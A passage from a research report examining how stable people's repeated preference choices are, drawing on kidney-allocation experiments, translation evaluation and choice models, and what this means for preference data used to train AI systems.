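The 91% probably overstates how often people were unaware. The explanation page showed one answer without the other, so participants had to recognise an unfamiliar text from memory. A switch also counted as noticed only if the participant explicitly wrote that this wasn't the answer they had picked, so anyone who was suspicious but said nothing counted as unaware. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switching, and nine described it in a questionnaire afterwards without having objected to a single switch. Some explanations also fitted the participant's original choice better than the answer on the screen.

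More importantly, the experiment doesn't measure retest agreement, because noticing a switch is different from making the same choice again. A participant who missed all four switches could still make the same 20 choices a week later by rereading both answers and weighing them the same way. Another who caught every switch by remembering the wording could choose differently the following week.

The common safeguard of asking people to confirm or explain their choices is less reliable if people tend to accept whatever choice the screen attributes to them. In that case, the pop-up confirmations in the second kidney experiment are weaker evidence that misclicks were rare. The problem is probably smaller for choices between kidney patients, since five short features are easier to keep in mind than two unfamiliar passages of text.

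### Why there is so little evidence

Machine translation researchers were asking people to rank competing outputs long before RLHF became common. They routinely measured agreement between judges but neglected repeat judgements by the same person. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) reports that agreement between judges on pairwise rankings is usually about 0.3 on Cohen's kappa. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low agreement. In that paper's own experiment, judges were fooled by only 6 of 168 deliberately spoiled translations, yet two judges gave the same verdict only about half the time.

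It is harder to find out whether each judge would have repeated their own verdict. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) analysed data from two annual evaluation campaigns but did not calculate self-agreement on whole documents, because very few judges had scored the same document twice. The same gap affects research on AI judges. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether language models' judgements fit a single set of values but leaves the matching test on people to future research, so nobody can yet say whether the models are less consistent than the people they replace.

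Cost is one reason for the gap, since a developer who pays for each label gets more variety from a new pair than from asking the same person about an old one. Wu points out that the usual RLHF method also assumes one annotation per pair is enough, which would make repeats unnecessary.

Datasets with several annotators per pair do at least set a lower limit on how steady those annotators are. Suppose one annotator picks answer A with probability p and another picks it with probability q, and that each judgement is independent. If each of them judged the pair twice, then

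average agreement with themselves = agreement with each other + (p − q)²

A square can't be negative, so on average people agree with themselves at least as often as with each other. If p is 90% and q is 50%, for example, the two people agree with each other 50% of the time and with themselves 66% of the time on average. This lower limit also holds when annotators can declare a tie, but it can fail if people's leanings shift between the two occasions.

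In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of AI-written answers. If their preferences were stable, they would have repeated their own choices at least that often. So the 68% from the three-day retest is not a general rate for AI-written text, and a different set of answers could easily give a higher one.

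The lower limit is much less informative for the Anthropic dataset, because Wu's participants chose the same answer as the existing label only 56% of the time. Retest agreement could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. As with the InstructGPT contractors, single labels can't narrow that range.

A proper measurement could be small by the field's standards. Estimating a retest agreement of around 68% to within three percentage points takes about 930 independent repeats. The Anthropic dataset contains 160,800 training pairs, so 930 repeats would have added about 0.6% to the labelling.

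## Why are some choices more unstable than others?

People change their answers most often when the two options seem about equally good to them. The evidence for this cause of instability is stronger than the evidence for haste, slips or forgetting. Answers also seem to be less stable when each option is better in some ways and worse in others, even when the overall difference between the options is the same.

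### Measuring how close a call is

A comparison that is close for one person may be easy for another, so researchers have to estimate closeness separately for each participant. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both do this with the Bradley-Terry weights that they fit to each participant's choices. They score the two patients with those weights and take the absolute difference. Keswani and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that harder comparisons get higher numbers:

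difficulty = −|sum of weight × (A's value − B's value)|

A participant comparing the two kidney patients from the start of the report might have these (invented) weights: 0.2 for each year of life gained, 0.5 for each dependent, 0.3 for each year of waiting, 0.05 for each weekly hour of work and −0.3 for each step up the obesity scale. Patient A's five extra years of life are worth 1.0, the extra dependent 0.5 and being one step lower on the obesity scale 0.3, for a total of 1.8. Patient B's two extra years of waiting are worth 0.6 and the 20 extra weekly hours of work 1.0, for a total of 1.6, so Patient A is ahead by only 0.2.

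The table shows what happens if Patient B would gain fewer years from the transplant and nothing else changes.

| Years Patient B would gain | Score gap | Chance of choosing Patient A | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 55% | about 50.5% |
| 11 | 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 96% |

When the gap is 0.2, a participant who is asked again gives a different answer almost half the time, compared with about one time in 28 when the gap is 4.

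### What the kidney studies found

In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, participants answered the controversial scenarios more consistently when their own weights gave the two patients more different scores. The correlation between the score gap and response stability was 0.43 (0.54 using ranks). A correlation of 0.43 means that the gap accounts for about 18% of the variation in stability. The easy scenarios showed no such relationship because nearly everyone gave the same answer every time.

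Boerstler and colleagues also ran a regression on all six scenarios that allowed for some participants being more stable than others. Predicted stability was 86% when the two scores were equal, and rose by 2.2 percentage points for each point of difference between them. These points are on a different scale from those in the table above, because the researchers rescaled each participant's weights to the same overall length. The 86% is surprisingly high, since someone choosing at random would average only about 59%. The scores may leave out something that participants consistently care about, or a straight line may fit badly when the difference is near zero.

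Keswani and colleagues' regression, on 404 participants, included two more predictors.

| Predictor | Coefficient | What it means for response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −0.043 | 4.3 points lower for each point by which the score gap shrinks |
| Spread of importance across features | −0.117 | About 8 points lower for someone who weighs four features equally than for someone who weighs two |
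| Average response time on the scenario | −0.081 | About 8 points lower at a participant's slowest speed than at their fastest |

The measure of how widely importance is spread is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each feature's share of the total importance. Entropy is zero for a participant who uses only one feature and about 2.1 for one who weighs all eight equally. The 8 points come from the 0.69 rise in entropy between two equally weighted features and four.

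The response-time result is the weakest of the three. Its standard error is 0.032, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points. That effect is also for the full gap between a participant's fastest and slowest answers, and average times on two scenarios rarely differ by that much.

### Features that pull in opposite directions

The evidence is mixed on whether choices are less stable when the patients differ in more ways and there is more to keep in mind. Boerstler and colleagues found no clear pattern, and in their first experiment participants' choices were less stable on scenarios with three differences than on those with four. Keswani and colleagues found clearly lower stability on scenarios with more trade-offs.

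The two results are compatible if we distinguish the number of differences between the options from how much those differences conflict. The table below counts how many features favour each patient in Boerstler and colleagues' scenarios, assuming that people favour patients who have dependents, a long wait, no criminal record and so on.

| Repeated scenarios | Features that differ | How they divide | Average response stability |
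|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, three easy | 3 or 4 | All favour one patient | About 99% |
| First experiment, three divisive | 3 | Two against one | 90–95% |
| Second experiment, two easy | 3 or 4 | All favour one patient | 99.4–99.6% |
| Second experiment, one easy | 5 | Four against one | 99.0% |
| Second experiment, three divisive | 5 | Three against two | 86–88% |

Five of the six easy scenarios involved no trade-off. The sixth had as many differences as the divisive ones, but four of its five features favoured the same option. In Keswani and colleagues' study, participants were likewise more consistent on two lopsided scenarios, where the options differed on all eight features, than on two where the options differed on only four, with two favouring each option.

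But trade-offs also tend to bring the total scores closer together, so the kidney studies can't show whether conflict matters in its own right. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, separate the two. They propose that the ease of a comparison depends on a ratio:

ease = |difference in total value| / sum of the absolute differences on each feature

The ratio is 1 when every difference favours the same option, and falls towards zero as the advantages cancel out. In the example above where Patient B would gain 11 years, Patient A's advantages add up to 3.6 and Patient B's to 1.6. The score gap is 2 and the combined advantages are 5.2, so the ratio is 0.38. If the patients were identical except that one would gain ten more years, the score gap would still be 2, but the ratio would be 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient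 in both cases, whereas Shubatt and Yang's model predicts much steadier answers in the second.

Shubatt and Yang tested this with phone plans that had between two and four kinds of charge. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data usage they knew, and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. Each participant made 50 choices, ten of which were repeats. When one plan was better in nearly every respect, people changed their choice on the repeat about 5% of the time. With the strongest trade-offs, they did so more than four times as often. The relationship between trade-offs and instability was unchanged after controlling for how much money separated the plans.

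For lotteries, the share of changed answers rose from 16% to nearly 30%, even though the repeats were back to back. Choices between payments at different dates showed a similar rise. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this effect with a single score for each option, because it treats all comparisons with the same score gap as equally hard.

### Why close calls are slow as well as unsteady

Decision scientists noticed the effect of closeness long before anyone trained AI on preferences. *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reports an experiment in which people were offered the same gambles repeatedly for small amounts of real money. As the prize grew, people accepted more often, rather than switching abruptly from always refusing to always accepting. Psychologists had seen the same gradual pattern when people judged which of two lines was longer or which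 of two lights was brighter. People made more mistakes and took longer when the difference was small.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) showed each of 103 participants the same 37 pairs of lotteries four times. In 81% of cases, a participant chose the same lottery all four times, but all except three participants changed their answer on at least one pair. Participants changed their answers more often when they valued the two lotteries nearly equally.

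Evidence-accumulation models try to explain why. The best known, the drift-diffusion model, treats a decision as a running tally that starts at zero. At each moment, the person considers something about the options, and the tally moves towards one or the other. On average it drifts towards the better option, but each step is partly random. The person chooses an option when the tally reaches the threshold on that option's side.

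If the options are far apart in value, the drift is strong and the tally nearly always ends on the same side. If they are close, the drift is weak and chance often decides which threshold the tally reaches. With a drift of v, thresholds at a and −a, and random steps of a standard size, the formulas are:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is Bradley-Terry with a score gap of 2av, so the drift-diffusion model offers one possible explanation for why choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve. It also predicts that decisions get faster as the gap grows. A decision at a gap of 2 should take 76% as long as a choice between two equally good options, and a decision at a gap of 4 should take 48% as long.

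Boerstler and colleagues' participants did take longer over harder scenarios, though the difference was smaller than this. In the second experiment, they averaged 7.5 to 7.8 seconds on the easy scenarios and 8.8 to 9.8 seconds on the controversial ones. They spent part of that time reading about the patients and clicking a button, which should take about as long in every scenario.

People also seem to have some sense of which of their choices are unstable. *Evidence or Confidence* pooled data from several experiments in which participants rated items, chose between them and said how confident they were. Their choices followed their own ratings much more closely when they were confident. They took 0.84 seconds longer over close choices made with low confidence than over clear choices made with high confidence. In the small three-day retest of AI-written answers, strong preferences also appeared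 more stable than slight ones.

Uncertainty about how good two options are is different from how close they are in value. Someone may be sure that two familiar snacks are about equally good, or may have little idea how much they would like either of two unfamiliar ones. In *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, people's choices matched their earlier ratings better when they were more confident about the value of both items. People could therefore choose inconsistently between two unfamiliar passages of AI-written text, even if one is clearly better on a careful reading.

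### Haste, slips and memory

Boerstler and colleagues found evidence against haste as the main cause of instability. On the scenario that divided participants most evenly, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. The medians were closer, at 8 and 6 seconds, so some very slow answers contributed to the gap. Restricting the analysis to answers that took at least nine seconds didn't raise average stability across all the repeated scenarios, which was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers.

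The comparison of 13.7 and 9.1 seconds combines answers from different people. Participants who gave the same answer every time contributed only usual answers, and they may have answered quickly because they found the scenario easy. The gap therefore doesn't show that any individual slowed down before giving an unusual answer.

Slowness is more likely to be a symptom of difficulty than a cause of instability. This may also explain why Keswani and colleagues found a separate effect of response time. Their score gap only estimates how close a comparison was for the participant, so a slow answer can be a sign that it was closer than estimated.

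Haste can still make choices less stable. In the drift-diffusion model, a person in a hurry sets a lower threshold, and so answers faster and less consistently. Slower answers can therefore be less stable, if the comparison is harder, or more stable, if the person is taking more care. Keswani and colleagues' most erratic participants, whose session models also disagreed with each other, answered faster than another group who wavered on the repeated scenarios but had steadier models. Some of the most erratic participants may have been rushing.

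Misclicks can explain very little of the instability in the kidney experiments. The easy scenarios are better evidence for this than the pop-up window, where participants went back fewer than 2% of the times it appeared. People should misclick about as often on easy comparisons as on hard ones, yet participants gave their usual answer to the easy ones at least 99% of the time. Misclicks therefore account for at most about 1% of answers, whereas 12–14% of answers to the controversial scenarios in the second experiment went against the participant's usual choice. By the same reasoning, participants can't have answered at random more than about 2% of the time, because half of their random answers would have matched their usual one.

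People can waver without forgetting their earlier answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed an earlier lottery experiment in which participants saw each pair three times in a row and knew they would. About 71% of them still changed their answer at least once, and only on pairs that the original researchers had classified as hard.

Some of those participants probably varied their answers on purpose. In another part of the experiment, 29% paid to let a coin decide at least once. To test whether deliberate variation explains ordinary instability, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also let their own participants choose a mixture directly, such as a three-in-four chance of playing the first lottery. The mixtures people chose didn't match how often they had picked each lottery over the four showings. Deliberate variation is even less likely in the kidney studies, where the repeats were disguised.

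A person might also forget what they were aiming for. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021), in *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, tested this by showing people a tilted cube and, after a delay of up to 30 seconds, asking which of five others was closest to it in orientation. Longer delays weakened people's memory of the cube but didn't make their choices less consistent. However, the choices were indistinguishable from random ones to begin with, so they had little consistency to lose, and the experiment doesn't settle whether forgetting makes choices less stable.

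The preceding comparisons may also influence an answer. Someone who has just seen several patients with no dependents might pay more attention to dependents in the next pair. Spicer and Sanborn controlled the order of trials in two experiments on risky choices and found strong evidence that order had no effect on consistency. They attribute the inconsistency mainly to noise within the person. Moral choices could be more sensitive to order, but there is no obvious reason to expect this with randomly generated kidney patients.

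### Is the explanation circular?

A serious objection to the difficulty measure is that it depends on the same wavering choices it is used to explain. Researchers call a comparison close when the two patients get similar scores under weights estimated from the participant's own choices. If someone picks each patient half the time, the model will tend to give the patients similar scores, so finding that people waver on close calls would not be a discovery. Mosteller and Nogee's method had this feature too, since they treated a person as indifferent to a gamble that the person accepted half the time.

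The problem most directly affects Boerstler and colleagues' analysis. They fitted the weights to all of a participant's comparisons, apparently including the repeated ones, which made up 120 of the 600 answers in the second experiment. A participant who flipped a coin every time might by chance pick Patient A in 14 of the 20 showings of a repeated comparison. That would give a stability of 70%, but it would also push the fitted weights towards a higher score for Patient A. The score gap and stability can therefore rise together even in someone with no preferences.

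Keswani and colleagues avoid this by fitting the weights only on scenarios that weren't repeated. Chance variation in the answers to a repeated scenario then has no effect on the weights that define its difficulty. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues likewise estimate each person's preferences from a separate set of 20 lottery pairs.

This removes the direct overlap, but Bradley-Terry weights reflect how consistently a person answers as well as what they care about. Suppose two participants have the same priorities, but one answers more erratically. That participant gets smaller weights on every feature, so a gap of 2 between two options' scores might shrink to 1. All the comparisons then look harder for that participant, who is also likely to change their answers more often on repeated comparisons. The difficulty measure would therefore predict instability even if the closeness of the options had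 no effect on any individual participant's stability.

Boerstler and colleagues' rescaling deals with this second problem by giving every participant weights of the same overall size. But neither study combined rescaled weights with separate scenarios. Both regressions allow for some participants being steadier than others, which helps. A more convincing test would use weights from each participant's answers to other scenarios to check whether they change their answers more often when the options are closer for them.

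The objection applies more strongly to the result about the number of features. Keswani and colleagues calculated the spread of importance from all 60 answers in a session, including the repeats. If a participant answers erratically, chance patterns can spread importance across many features, so someone who seems to weigh eight considerations may only be hard to predict.

Evidence from outside the choices makes it unlikely that the finding is entirely circular. Keswani and colleagues fixed the trade-offs in their repeated scenarios before the main study began, and participants were less consistent on the ones designed to be harder. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, participants rated each item twice. They chose the item with the higher average rating more often when the ratings were further apart, and less often when their two ratings of the same item varied more. In *Value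 certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, people's choices also depended on the gap between their ratings, and they chose the higher-rated option 77% of the time. These two rating studies measure agreement between ratings and choices, which isn't quite the same as whether people repeat a choice.

The phone-plan experiment gives the clearest evidence because Shubatt and Yang set how much each charge mattered, so they didn't need to infer anyone's preferences. People still changed their answers more when the trade-offs were harder. But saving a customer money is mostly arithmetic, while choosing between patients also requires deciding what matters. Overall, it is fairly safe to say that close calls and trade-offs make answers less stable, but the size of the effect in the kidney regressions is much less certain.

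Separate scenarios also can't protect against a change in the person's priorities. Suppose a participant puts years of life first one week and dependents first the next. Weights fitted to both weeks will fall somewhere in between, so the choice between a patient who would gain more years and one with more dependents will look close, even though the participant found it easy both times.

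## Do people change the rule they judge by, or only single answers?

People probably do both, but noisy single answers could explain much of what looks like a changing rule. A participant whose priorities shift from one week to the next has changed the rule. Another participant might weigh every feature the same way throughout but still change answers when two patients score almost equally. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) makes the same distinction for risky choices, between preferences that vary with the person's state and errors in reporting a fixed preference.

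Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these two people, since both choose Patient A on one day and Patient B on another. The kidney researchers therefore also checked whether the rule that fitted the whole set of answers from one session would fit those from the others.

### Comparing one session's rule with another's

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model, called a session model, to each participant's answers from each session. Each model used the features of both patients and the differences between them to predict the participant's choice. They tried logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the Bradley-Terry model does, and random forests. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so it can also capture rules with thresholds.

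Each model then predicted the choice for every possible pair of patients, which meant 6,561 comparisons in the first experiment and 5.76 million in the second. Model stability is how often the models from two of a person's sessions predicted the same choice.

A simulated judge with a fixed rule served as a comparison. In the second experiment, it gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer. It broke ties by choosing the patient with more elderly dependents, then the one who would gain more years of life, then the less obese one, and finally the one who could work more hours. The judge answered the same scenarios as the participants and always followed this rule. Its session models still disagreed sometimes, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine the rule.

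The table shows average agreement between random forests, with logistic regression in brackets.

| Models compared | Answers behind each model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | About 60 | 81% (85%) | 80% (83%) |
| Different people, all sessions | Several hundred | 75% (80%) | 73% (78%) |
| Simulated judge, different sessions | About 60 | 88% (90%) | 89% (89%) |

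Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between the participants and the simulated judge as evidence that participants change their decision-making model across sessions. They were also surprised that participants agreed with themselves only five to seven points more than with other people.

That second comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. A session model has about 60 answers to learn from and so contains much more error than a model fitted to all of someone's sessions. If the error is random and the larger models are roughly right, two different people's session models in the second experiment would agree about

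0.5 + 2 × (0.796 − 0.5) × (0.734 − 0.5) = 0.64

of the time. On this estimate, people agree with themselves about 16 points more than with each other.

### Why the simulated judge sets too high a standard

The simulated judge never errs, which weakens the comparison with real participants. If a participant has a fixed rule but sometimes answers against it, each session will contain a few misleading answers, usually on different comparisons. The session models will then agree less, even though the rule never changes. A fairer benchmark would be a simulated judge that has a fixed rule but errs as often as the participants do.

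The formula for converting agreement into stability gives a rough estimate of the session models' error rates. If the models depart from the underlying rule independently of each other, the judge's 88.6% agreement implies that each model gets about 6% of comparisons wrong, and the participants' 79.6% implies about 12%. Noisy answers would therefore have to double the error rate to explain the whole gap between the judge and the participants. Participants went against their usual answer in about 7% of showings of the repeated scenarios, which would be about four answers in a session of 60. Four contrary answers could plausibly explain much of the gap, but testing this would take a simulation, and neither kidney study reports one.

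The judge's rule is also unusually easy to learn. Waiting time had four possible values in the second experiment, so two randomly generated patients differed on it three times out of four. The judge decided 75% of random comparisons on waiting time alone, and 94% using only waiting time and dependents. If a participant balances all five features, a model has to learn a more complicated rule from the same 60 answers, so even a perfectly consistent participant might score below the simulated judge.

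Boerstler and colleagues checked whether chance variation in the fitting procedure was the cause. They reshuffled each participant's full data 30 times and found that the resulting models agreed on 90–98% of comparisons. But these models drew on hundreds of answers and shared many of them, so the check doesn't show how much two models would differ if each had a separate set of 60 answers.

Another analysis of the same data suggests that one fixed rule per person predicts people's answers quite well. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, pooled each participant's sessions, removed the repeated scenarios and fitted a single model to 70% of the remaining answers. The best models predicted 90% of the answers not used for fitting.

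Noise, drift and any failure of the model to capture the person's rule together account for the other 10%. High accuracy alone doesn't rule out drift. If all the errors came from drift, the rules in two sessions could differ on as many as 20% of comparisons. But noise probably causes a large share of the errors, since in the housing survey described earlier, more than half of the disagreement found after two weeks was already present in the first sitting.

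Cousins and colleagues also simulated a judge with a fixed rule and noisy answers. This judge gave a patient one point for gaining more years than the other patient, one for having dependents and one for waiting more than six years, then added random noise to the difference in points. Their model predicted only 76% of the judge's choices. So a judge can be much less predictable than the average participant without changing its rule.

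### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues fitted logistic session models in their larger study and compared their predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would match if each picked at random but kept its own overall rate of choosing Patient A. If each chooses Patient A about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and two models that agree on 80% of comparisons score 0.6.

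The weak decline in model stability over time mentioned earlier is a Spearman (rank) correlation of −0.12. The correlation is mistakenly described as positive in the paper's text, but the coefficient is negative and the stated conclusion is that agreement declines. This decline is better evidence of drift than the gap between participants and the simulated judge, because constant noise would reduce agreement equally at every interval.

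The correlation of −0.12 is still weak evidence, and it accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in ranks. The longest gaps also tend to involve a participant's first session, when the task was new. If people settled into a rule after that session and then kept to it, the same decline could appear.

Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 participants at the median on both average response stability and cumulative model stability. They proposed three explanations for the patterns in the resulting groups.

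| Answers to repeated scenarios | Session models | People | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relying more on the most important feature |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Relying more on the most important feature |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Wavering under a steady rule |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Reweighting the features |

Of the 404 people, 300 were either steady on both measures or unsteady on both. If the two kinds of stability were unrelated, that number would be about 202. The correlation between the two measures was 0.65.

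Noise could explain much of that correlation. Someone who answers erratically will change more answers to the repeated scenarios, and their session models will also disagree. The two measures also share some data, because Keswani and colleagues fitted the session models to all 60 answers, including the 12 to repeated scenarios.

The measure of cumulative model stability is also flawed because it depends on how many sessions a participant completed. The paper defines it as the sum of the scores for each pair of consecutive sessions, but participants completed between three and five sessions. Someone who scores 0.6 every time gets a total of 1.2 after three sessions and 2.4 after five. Some people may therefore have been put in an "unsteady" group only because they did fewer sessions.

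### Testing the three explanations

The best-supported claim is that some people come to rely more on their most important feature. In both groups with steady answers, the session models' importance became concentrated on fewer features over time. Entropy, which measures how widely importance is spread, correlated with session number at −0.23 in one group and −0.19 in the other. The way the groups were formed doesn't guarantee such a trend, and a constant level of noise wouldn't produce one.

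However, the trend could have causes other than people changing their priorities. Erratic answers raise entropy, so entropy would also fall if participants kept the same rule and made fewer mistakes with practice. The sample also changed, since only 132 of the 404 participants reached the fifth session. Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants may have been getting tired and simplifying the task, or may have been working out what they really thought. Whether an AI system should follow the later answers depends partly on which of these happened.

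Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities that can conflict, with no settled way to trade them off. Someone might want a runaway trolley to spare as many people as possible and also to spare their mother. If a survey forces this person to choose, they might fall back on their top priority or pick at random. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, such forced answers made the fitted model much less accurate on some measures and modestly less accurate on others. Participants who fell back on their top priority more often as the sessions went on could seem to care more about one feature, even if their priorities stayed the same.

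The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models may have wavered while keeping the same rule, which fits the earlier finding about close calls. Their models spread importance across many features, and the spread barely changed over time (r = −0.08, p = 0.2). Someone who balances many considerations will often find two patients nearly equal, and so give different answers without changing how they weigh anything. But Keswani and colleagues selected this group for having steady models, so the steadiness is partly a result of that selection.

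The least secure claim is that the 153 people in the last group reweighted their features. It relies on model shift, which adds up the squared changes in each feature's importance from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues report that model shift rose strongly over the sessions in this group (r = 0.74). But model shift is a running total of squares, so it can't fall. Someone whose measured importances changed by the same small amount each time would have totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, a perfect correlation with session number. Random errors in fitting the session models would also make model shift rise steadily.

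This group did have high levels of model shift, but the researchers had selected them for something close to that. Keswani and colleagues say these participants may simply have answered more randomly. Trained models also predicted their choices worst, which would happen whether they were changing their rules or answering carelessly.

### How people explain their kidney choices

Interviews can show some of the reasoning that a list of choices leaves out. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant talked through three comparisons. One comparison set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two were the same for everyone and came from earlier research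 in which many people had changed their answers.

Many participants described rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature's value non-linearly. For example, one considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because one bereaved child's suffering seemed as important as that of two. Another compared years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Some gave each patient a point for every advantage. One gave waiting time more weight in the last comparison than in the one before, because the patients were more alike on everything else.

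If a logistic model gives each feature a single weight, the weights that best fit such a rule will depend on which comparisons the session contained. Session models could then differ even if the person had a fixed rule and made no mistakes. This is probably a small part of the explanation on average. Random forests can represent thresholds, yet participants' forests still agreed less than the simulated judge's. Cousins and colleagues' models also allow for thresholds and for one feature affecting the weight of others, but they predicted choices at most about one percentage point better than logistic regression.

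The interviews also provide direct evidence that people sometimes change the rule itself. While explaining their reasoning, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, but then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. With only 20 participants, the share of people who would do this could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Giving reasons to an interviewer may also prompt second thoughts that wouldn't occur to someone clicking through 60 comparisons.

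Another six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Someone without that information might imagine a patient's dependents as toddlers one day and teenagers the next, and so choose differently while applying the same rule.

Asking people for their rule would not fully solve the problem, because they don't always describe it accurately. In the larger study, participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the features' importance in the fitted models was largest in the two groups with steady answers. People in those groups had apparently rated more features as influential than they used.

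### Separating drift from noise

Some evidence that people change their rules survives these objections. A constant level of noise around a fixed rule can't explain why session models agree less as time passes, why some people's models narrow to fewer features, or why interviewees revise what they think is relevant. But the changes could be small, and neither kidney study shows how many people they affect.

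The most direct test would compare repeats of a question within a session to repeats in different sessions. Suppose a person chooses Patient A with probability p in one session and q in another. As with two annotators, average agreement within sessions exceeds agreement across sessions by (p − q)², which is zero if the person's leaning hasn't changed.

If someone chooses Patient A 90% of the time on Monday and 60% on Thursday, their answers will agree, on average, 67% of the time within a session and 58% across sessions. Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment and the larger study showed each repeated scenario twice per session, so their data allow this comparison, but neither paper reports the two kinds of agreement separately. Remembering earlier answers could raise agreement within a session, which could be mistaken for drift, although the shuffled layouts should limit this.

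A second test would use all the answers. Researchers could divide each session's answers into random halves, fit a model to each half, and check whether two halves of the same session agree more than halves of different sessions. Every model would be fitted to the same number of answers, about 30, so noise and small samples would lower both levels of agreement equally, and any remaining difference would point to a change between sessions. The answers that Cousins and colleagues analysed are public, so if the files record which session each answer came from, other researchers could run this test without recruiting participants.

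## Is there a settled preference behind the changing answers?

Most people whose choice between two kidney patients changes seem to have a real preference that is too weak to produce the same answer every time. There is less evidence on AI-written text, where some changed answers probably come from people who saw no difference they cared about. A retest alone can't distinguish these cases, because several states of mind can lead to the same pair of answers.

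### Seven readings of a changed answer

Suppose someone gives the kidney to Patient A on Monday and to Patient B on Thursday. This may be a reporting error, in which the person preferred A all along but misread Thursday's question. Clayton and colleagues formalize this idea by assuming that each respondent has a fixed preference in every comparison, and that the recorded answer is the opposite of that preference with some probability below 50%, called the swap error. A swap error of about 15% would produce the 75% agreement they found typical. The best evidence for this explanation is that people answer simple survey questions more consistently than complicated ones, which give them more to misread.

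In a random utility model, a person who gives different answers to the same question is correctly reporting how they valued the patients each time. This explains why people change their answers most often on close calls. But repeating the question can't show whether someone's valuation changed or they misreported a settled preference. If the swap error can differ from pair to pair, as Clayton and colleagues' formula allows, a settled preference for A with a 15% swap error predicts the same answers as an 85% chance of valuing A more highly.

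The person may also be indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who sees two patients as equally deserving can choose differently on different days while following the same rule, though they add that the patients themselves are not indifferent to the choice. Or the person may find the patients incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. For example, someone might have no way to weigh five extra years of life against the needs of an elderly dependent. Incomparability would explain why some choices stay hard even after one option gets slightly better.

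A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people don't hold a complete ranking of options in advance but build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant. The classic evidence is the preference reversal, in which someone picks one option in a direct choice but scores the other higher when rating them separately, which wouldn't happen if people were looking up a fixed ranking.

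A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and replies to be polite or to avoid seeming ignorant. Non-attitudes are most plausible for remote or trivial subjects. Someone whose answer changes may also have really changed their mind, as some of the kidney interviewees did while explaining their reasoning.

The readings make different predictions if a researcher does more than repeat the question.

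| Reading | Patient A gains one more year of life | The survey offers "no preference" | Someone points out the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting error | Little effect | Few people take it | The person identifies the wrong answer |
| Random utility | A wins slightly more often | People take it on close calls | Both answers seemed right at the time |
| Indifference | A wins every time | People take it consistently | Either answer will do |
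| Incomparability | Answers stay split | People take it if it doesn't imply equality | Neither answer was a mistake |
| Constructed preference | Depends on whether it draws attention to years of life | Depends on what comes to mind | The person may revise to fit the latest consideration |
| Non-attitude | No effect | People take it if it isn't embarrassing | The person has no reason to defend either answer |
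| Change of mind | Little effect | Few people take it | The person defends the newer answer |

### The argument over political opinions

Political scientists have argued about these readings since 1964, when Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* examined Americans' answers to the same policy questions over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. First answers predicted third answers about as well as second answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the first answers should have been worse predictors.

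Converse concluded that some of the public had opinions that never changed, and the rest had no opinion and answered at random. He called this the "black and white" model. It fitted almost perfectly for answers about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. The fit was somewhat worse on other issues, where he suspected that a small "third force" of people had really changed their minds.

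If a share c of the public holds fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, the chance that the same person gives the same answer twice is c + (1 − c)/2. If this chance is 65%, c is 30%, which would mean that seven in ten people have no opinion on a typical question.

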